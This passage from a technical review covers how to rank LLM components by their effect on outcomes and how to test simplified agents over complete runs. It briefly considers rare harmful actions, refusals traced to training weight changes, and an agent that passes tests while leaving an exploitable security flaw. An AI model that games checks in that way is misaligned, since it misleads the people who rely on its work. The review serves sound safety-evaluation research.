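They also amplified the selected components, by 10 percent in some examples. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct after they amplified neurons chosen by different methods. Integrated Gradients is an older method that also averages over activation levels, but here it attributes the log probability of the answer tokens in a fixed text.

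| Neurons amplified | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.7 |
| Random | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Largest activations | 82.6 | 63.4 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.9 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 29.3 |
| IPG | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

IPG did at least as well as the alternatives on every test, but the gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 were only two to three points. On AIME, correct answers rose from three to six, and simply amplifying the largest activations did as well. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying the largest activations scored 43.0 percent, compared with 42.4 for IPG with neurons and 44.0 for IPG with autoencoder features. Other baselines, including features that respond to words such as "wait" and vectors that separate correct reasoning from random text, usually helped less than IPG with features.

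The choice of reward makes a large difference. In a separate comparison on Qwen, rating answers with a reward model gave 35.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and checking only the final answer gave 26.8 percent. The final-answer reward also gave 64.2 percent on MATH-500, no better than Integrated Gradients in the table, although the two experiments may have used different settings. Rewarding length instead of correctness identified neurons that could shorten the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without reducing its accuracy. A low score for accuracy therefore does not rule out an effect on safety.

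Two features of the published formula limit its use for long runs. First, it differentiates each token's log probability only with respect to the activation at the same position, so it leaves out effects through stored activations. In the process with three-bit groups, the activation that stores the first bit would get no credit for the third. Second, the formula uses runs from the unedited model, whereas the proof that the scores add up to the total effect uses runs from the model at each activation level. If the unedited model takes a harmful action once in 10,000 runs, a few hundred runs will probably contain no example of it. If they contain none, every answer has the same safety rating, so every advantage is zero and the component that prevents the action gets a score of zero.

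### Learning a ranking of components

Scoring components one at a time also fails when they can compensate for one another. Suppose two attention heads carry the same instruction, and a model succeeds 80 percent of the time with one or both heads but 20 percent of the time with neither. Removing either head alone has no effect, so both would seem dispensable, yet removing both lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points. Testing every combination is impractical when there are many components, because *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets.

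*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of components by changing many of them together. Each component has an adjustable score. At every training step, the program chooses a random number *k* and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*. A component with weight 0.7 keeps 70 percent of its normal activation and takes the other 30 percent from its activation on a different input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to improve the model's output. Because the same scores are used for every *k*, the ten best components are always among the hundred best, like nested Russian dolls.

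On the circuit benchmark MIB, where answers are short, this method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Arora and colleagues prove that a single training step reproduces older gradient methods, so the improvement must come from further training. In the example with two interchangeable heads, the method could rank one high and the other low. The low ranking would mean the model can do without the second head as long as it keeps the first.

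A second version handles measures of behavior that cannot be differentiated, such as a judge's rating of a complete answer. It compares a model before and after further training to find which weight changes caused a difference in behavior. At each step, the program mixes the two sets of weights according to the current scores, samples a group of answers from the mixed model, rates them, and adjusts the scores with a policy gradient. Arora and colleagues used this method to trace a model's refusals of harmful requests largely to a small share of the weight changes from its training.

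This version takes its text from the edited model, so its ranking reflects situations that the edits create. However, the model has to generate new text at every step. The method also produces only a ranking, so the researcher still needs rollouts to measure how much each removal worsens the run's outcome.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, apply a similar idea to stored activations. They give each attention head an adjustable gate between reading the whole text and reading only its opening and most recent tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, while a penalty pushes the gates towards the shorter view. Without safeguards, training collapsed. As the gates closed, the model solved fewer problems and the reward provided less guidance, but the penalty kept closing gates. Using 3,000 training problems the model could already solve, and reducing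 the penalty when accuracy fell, stabilized the training.

### How often do the rankings disagree?

Li and colleagues offer one of the few direct comparisons. They set random groups of neurons to zero while a model solved MATH-500 problems. They then built a reference set, about 5 percent of the neurons, from the groups whose removal reduced accuracy most, and measured how much of this set each attribution method found.

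| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (about 550 tokens per answer) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (about 4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Neuron Shapley | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| AttnLRP | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| IPG | 30.5% | 24.6% |

On the model with longer answers, the three standard methods did no better than chance. However, the reference set is noisy, because a group may contain one important neuron and many unimportant ones. Even a perfect method might score well below 100 percent, so the table cannot give an exact rate of disagreement.

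Experiments on whole layers show a similar gap. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU. Only the first few layers seemed critical when they scored the likelihood of the answer options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in accuracy when the models had to write out their answers. Both tests used the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models kept over 80 percent of their accuracy on classification tasks after losing 20 to 25 percent of their layers, but did not consistently do so on GSM8K math problems.

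Song and colleagues also found single heads in Qwen3-8B's final layer whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Because these heads are in the final layer, they can affect later text only by changing the next-token distribution. A KL score computed on the model's own solutions would reflect that change. The likelihood tests may have missed the importance of the later layers partly because they were run on the wrong text, and not only because they didn't measure the outcome.

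Outcome-based rankings can also lead to better choices about what to remove. When Du and colleagues used one to choose 60 percent of the heads and limited those heads to the shorter view, R1-distilled Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.3 percent on a long reasoning test, down from 49.3. Choosing heads by how little the model's output changed in a single pass on a recall task gave 35.3 percent. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, at 58.3 against 55.5 percent. The two methods used different training tasks, which could explain part of the gap. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), ranking layers by their measured effect on accuracy produced better models after pruning than ranking them by gradients or by how much they changed the activations.

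These studies compare outcomes with several kinds of local score, and none reports how often ranking a model's components by KL would give a different result from ranking them by outcome. The closest test is the Nemotron-Nano experiment described earlier, where selecting a quarter of the heads by KL on fixed text gave the wrong set.

### Per-token scores as a first filter

Per-token scores are still useful because, by the performance difference lemma, an edit can change the outcome only if it changes the next-token distribution at some prefix the simplified model visits. A researcher can therefore use KL to find components that are safe to ignore, without relying on it to rank the rest.

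For this purpose, the score should be summed over each whole run and averaged over the original model's own runs. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in any outcome's probability to 5 percentage points if this average is below 0.005 nats. Scoring 20 saved traces with each of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's 1,920 heads removed separately would take about 160 million tokens, compared with more than 3 billion for the rollouts. But 20 traces may miss a rare decision that matters, so the sample should include prefixes where the most serious harms are possible.

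A large sum shows only that the component needs another test, since the difference may be as harmless as writing "Thus" instead of "So". Gradient methods such as IPG can help decide which of these components to test first, and rollouts can then measure the effects. The components that pass the filter also need to be tested together, because a hundred removals that are each harmless could do serious damage in combination, especially if some of the components were backups for others.

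## Testing relevance in agents that act over many steps

An agent's output changes files, web pages and what other people or programs do, and the agent then observes the results. If an internal edit makes the agent click a different link, its next decision depends on text that the original agent never saw. The chain rule still applies to such runs, because the environment's terms cancel wherever the two models share a history. But after the models first act differently, their histories differ, so a researcher has no common input on which to compare the models' activations.

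### How quickly two runs separate

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one action affects later steps. They used a web agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the agent received a summary of a live web page and chose one action from a list. The researchers deleted the action it had chosen at the first step and ran it again. One step later, the two runs chose the same page element in only 28 percent of pairs, and only 52 percent of the words on either run's page appeared on both. Agreement on the element stayed below 30 percent for the next two steps.

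The test forced the first actions to differ, so it doesn't show how often an internal edit would make two runs diverge. But it does show why activation patching is hard to use on agents. Patching needs two closely matched inputs, but within a step or two the runs may be on different parts of a website.

A researcher can still give both models the same input by using a history recorded from one of them. This is an open-loop test, the equivalent of fixed-text scoring for agents. In a closed-loop test, each model's actions enter its own history, as in a rollout.

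In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran a closed-loop test of an internal edit. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The copies exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. The researchers took the model's average activations after messages about mutual benefit and subtracted its average activations after self-interested messages. They then removed the resulting direction from the model's activations whenever it chose an action.

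Removing the direction at layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 7B made players switch actions between rounds 70 percent of the time, up from 6 percent. The same edit at layer 20 of Falcon 3 7B raised the switching rate by 58 percentage points. After the edit, Qwen's choices had an average entropy of 0.125 nats out of a possible 0.69, so the players were alternating with confidence rather than choosing at random.

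An average over actions could hide this change completely, because the cooperation rate is 50% both when every agent alternates and when half the agents always cooperate and the other half never do. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure computed within each run. Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison, so removing other directions at the same layers might have had a similar effect.

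### Predicting an error and finding its cause

Aghzal and colleagues mainly studied one kind of mistake, in which the agent names a page element that is not on the list. This happened 33 percent of the time in 300 runs with 2,071 actions. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that the list did not include.

A linear probe could predict these errors from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen invented action above a randomly chosen valid one 80 percent of the time. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations to push the agent towards valid actions. They also tried amplifying attention heads and weakening MLPs.

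| Edit | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, where the element's name begins | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Same direction, actions shown in a numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Probe direction, at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| All heads in layer 22 tripled, three MLPs halved | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Ten most influential heads tripled, three MLPs halved | 4.4% | 3.5% |

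Steering worked best after the agent had started to write its action. At the end of the prompt, where the probe could already predict the error, steering corrected fewer than half of the invented actions. The steering direction also worked much less well when the prompt used a numbered list instead of the original JSON.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 invented actions, which would give the 85 percent a confidence interval of about 72 to 93 percent. If the best edit worked equally well on all 2,071 actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 33 percent to between 9 and 10 percent, and half of those would be new errors. An action counted as valid if its element was on the list, whether or not it helped the agent finish its task, so the result applies only to single steps and not to whole runs.

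Editing a few components corrected at most 8.9 percent of the errors. When the researchers disturbed components one at a time, the agent often wrote garbled strings, whereas its ordinary errors named plausible search boxes that did not exist. The computation seems to be spread over many components, so testing them one at a time could make nearly all of them look dispensable.

Whether a detail matters can also change during a run. When the researchers added noise to the agent's representation of the action list, the effect depended on the agent's earlier actions. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could copy the name from its record of past actions. The agent may therefore need the stored list at its first step but no longer need it by its fifth. A test that covered only late steps would miss the damage from removing the list.

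### Choosing which steps to test

Testing every step of every run takes a lot of computation, and the agent's uncertainty seems a natural guide to which steps matter. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this guide in *From Uncertainty to Action* by inserting messages into the agent's context at every step. They didn't edit the model's internals, so the results concern which steps can change an outcome and don't identify any internal component.

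One study recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, one built on Gemma-4-31B and the other on Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks were writing code to operate simulated apps, doing household chores in a text game, and shopping in a simulated store. For every step except the last, a program replayed the recorded actions up to that point, inserted a message, and let the agent finish. It did this with each of four kinds of message: the agent's own reflection, a critic's feedback, a next action chosen by a stronger model, and guidance based on notes about past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

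The researchers also computed 14 measures of uncertainty from the agents' token probabilities. On the app tasks, these measures together distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of up to 0.73. But they were poor at predicting which steps within a failed run a message would help most. For guidance based on past failures, the best measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit. For every measure, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs.

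Chance explains some of this weakness, because each estimate of a message's benefit came from a single continuation. Replaying a run could alone change its result, even though the agents always chose their most probable token. On the household tasks, a program trained to rewind the Qwen agent without adding any message, at promising moments, raised its success rate by 9 points.

The best step at which to intervene also depended on the kind of message. Within a run, the rankings of steps for different kinds of message had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. A simplification may likewise have its own sensitive steps, which neither uncertainty nor another intervention would reveal. The first visible mistake is not a reliable guide either, because in runs that a message could rescue, that mistake usually came in the last third, while messages helped most in the middle.

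Training on measured outcomes worked better. A program that learned when to intervene from the outcomes of the continuations raised scores in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. On the app tasks with Gemma, success rose from 69.0 to 73.4 percent when the program could review a finished run and rewind it. The same program reached 69.3 percent when it was trained only on which runs had failed.

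### Information that helps only through a later action

Suppose a search agent must name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It finds a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. The agent can still use her name in its next search.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested how common such passages are. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 questions that usually required combining facts from two articles. The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They scored each document by combining the effects of its deletion on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They also measured each document's immediate usefulness by giving it and the question to a fresh copy of the model and checking whether the answer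 improved.

Across 23,322 deletions, the rank correlation between a document's immediate usefulness and its effect on the run was −0.026, or nearly zero. About 36 percent of the documents seemed to help the run although they were useless to the fresh reader. Replacing the reader's judgment with search-engine relevance scores gave a similar correlation of −0.016.

The 36 percent figure is less informative than it looks. Only 3.3 percent of the documents helped the fresh reader, so almost any document that affected the run would count toward the 36 percent. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that two unrelated measures with the same overall frequencies would produce nearly the same figure. Deleting a document also slightly improved the final answer on average, which suggests that many of the measured effects were accidental changes in how the run unfolded.

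Their analysis of names is better evidence for the proposed mechanism. Names concentrated in the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names found only in irrelevant ones. These experiments removed text rather than activations, but an internal edit could do similar damage by erasing the governor's name after the agent has read it. Testing the next search query would reveal the loss, but asking for the party immediately after the passage would not, because the agent could not have answered even without the edit.

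### Can an internal edit redirect a plan?

The clearest evidence comes from a game-playing agent that is not a language model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network has a grid of activations that matches the squares of the board. Linear probes on the activations at each square could predict whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction.

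The researchers then designed levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits that used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

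| Edited layer | Agent walks the longer route | With untrained probes | Agent pushes a box the longer way | With untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan that the probes decoded from the network also changed after the edit, so the edit seems to have altered the plan and not just the next move. Success rates with untrained probes varied widely (standard deviations of up to 38 points), but trained probes did better in every comparison. Part of the edit stayed active at every step, so the experiment does not show that a single brief change would redirect a whole run.

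Results from language-model agents are much weaker. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B that moves through a grid towards a goal. A decoder could predict the length of the agent's route from its activations with a median error of one step. When the researchers replaced activations in one layer with those from a run where the agent or goal was elsewhere and a different move was best, the agent's move did not change in any of 456 tests.

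*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between reading activations and editing them. Activations from the agent's reasoning predicted how strongly it would favor one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steering them produced the intended action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

Other experiments had more success. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), editing a model's internal belief about its opponent moved its strategy closer to the intended one in around 70 percent of trials, though the paper describes this influence as weak. In preliminary experiments in *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), steering an agent built on Llama 2 7B towards directions associated with success improved its accuracy. But none of these results shows a language-model agent carrying out a specific alternative plan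 over many steps, as the Sokoban agent did.

Failing to redirect an agent by editing an internal detail is poor evidence that the detail can be safely removed. To install a new plan, an edit must write it in a form that later layers can use and override any copies of the old plan elsewhere. Removal can change behavior just by destroying something the agent needs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, skipping a single attention or MLP block changed the action in up to 29 percent of cases, far more often than steering produced the intended action. Lorè and colleagues likewise changed whole games by removing one direction. Researchers therefore have to test the removal itself to know whether it is safe, preferably over complete runs.

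### A test protocol for a simplified model

Such a test needs an environment that the researcher can restore to an earlier state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call an environment forkable if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results after a restore as it would without one. They used forkable copies of software projects to train a coding agent. At up to four steps in each run, their program restored the project, made the agent take a different action and let it continue to the end. The training algorithm used the difference between the two final results as a measure of how good the original action had been.

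The same setup can compare an original model with a simplified one:

1. Before running anything, choose the horizon, the outcomes and harms to measure, and the largest acceptable change in each. A limit of 50 actions suits many coding tasks, but an agent that leaves notes for its later sessions needs a test that includes those sessions.
2. Build an environment whose snapshots include files, databases, running programs and the clock. Restore each snapshot several times, repeat the same actions, and check that the observations match.
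3. Record complete runs by both models and choose steps from each. Include random steps, steps where the models' next-token distributions differ most, and steps just before an agent can delete, send or buy something.
4. Restore each chosen step and sample many continuations for every row of the table below. Sample the first row twice, as a baseline for chance differences.

| Model that takes the chosen step | Model that takes all later steps | Effect, compared with the first row |
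|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | None |
| Simplified | Original | One changed decision |
| Original | Simplified | Changes after that decision |
| Simplified | Simplified | Total effect from that step on |

When one model takes over from the other, it should process the whole history again. Otherwise it would use the other model's stored activations, and the test would mix the effects of a decision with the effects of lost information.

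If a single changed decision does little harm but the total effect is large, the damage comes from later steps or builds up gradually. By the performance difference lemma, the effects of single decisions add up to the total change when the steps are taken from the simplified model's own runs. If every run has 30 steps and substituting the simplified model at one step lowers the success rate by 1 point on average, the simplified agent succeeds 30 points less often. Detecting a 1-point effect can take tens of thousands of continuations, while a few dozen complete runs of each model would usually reveal a 30-point loss. Complete runs are therefore best for measuring the overall loss, and substitution at one step for locating a few decisive errors.

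The task score should come from the final state of the environment, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests. To measure harms, the researcher should check the log of actions as well as the final state, and count failed attempts at harmful actions too. Other useful measures are the number of steps, how often the agent repeats or reverses its actions, and how many runs reach the step limit unfinished.

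### What the test costs and what it misses

The training runs in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* give a rough idea of the computing time needed. Generating 24,000 complete runs with a 14-billion-parameter agent took 164 hours on one H100, a widely used AI processor, or about 25 seconds per run. At that rate, 1,600 complete runs of each model, enough to detect a 5-point change in a success rate near 50 percent, would take about 22 processor-hours. Testing 100 chosen steps with 100 continuations for each row, plus a second set for the first row, requires 50,000 continuations. If each is half as long as a complete run, they would take about 170 processor-hours. Even then, the test could detect only changes of about 20 points or more at any single step.

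Larger models, longer tasks and environments that are slow to restore would all require more computing time. When Li and colleagues simulated a fourfold increase in the computing time needed for restoring and replaying, their training method lost its advantage over ordinary training with the same computing budget.

Even a large test can miss rare harms and the inputs an attacker would choose. If 1,600 runs of the simplified agent contain no harmful action, the true rate could still be almost 1,900 harmful runs per million.

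Requiring repeatable results excludes other cases. Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that behaved consistently across three reruns, but many real systems depend on timing, live websites or people. A simulated mailbox can record that an agent sent the wrong email, but not what the recipient does next. A test with one agent can also miss problems that arise when several agents respond to one another, as in the repeated games.

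Some harms appear only after the test run ends. An agent might fix a bug, pass every test and leave a security flaw that someone exploits months later. A longer run of the same task would not reveal the flaw unless the researcher also inspected the code for security problems.
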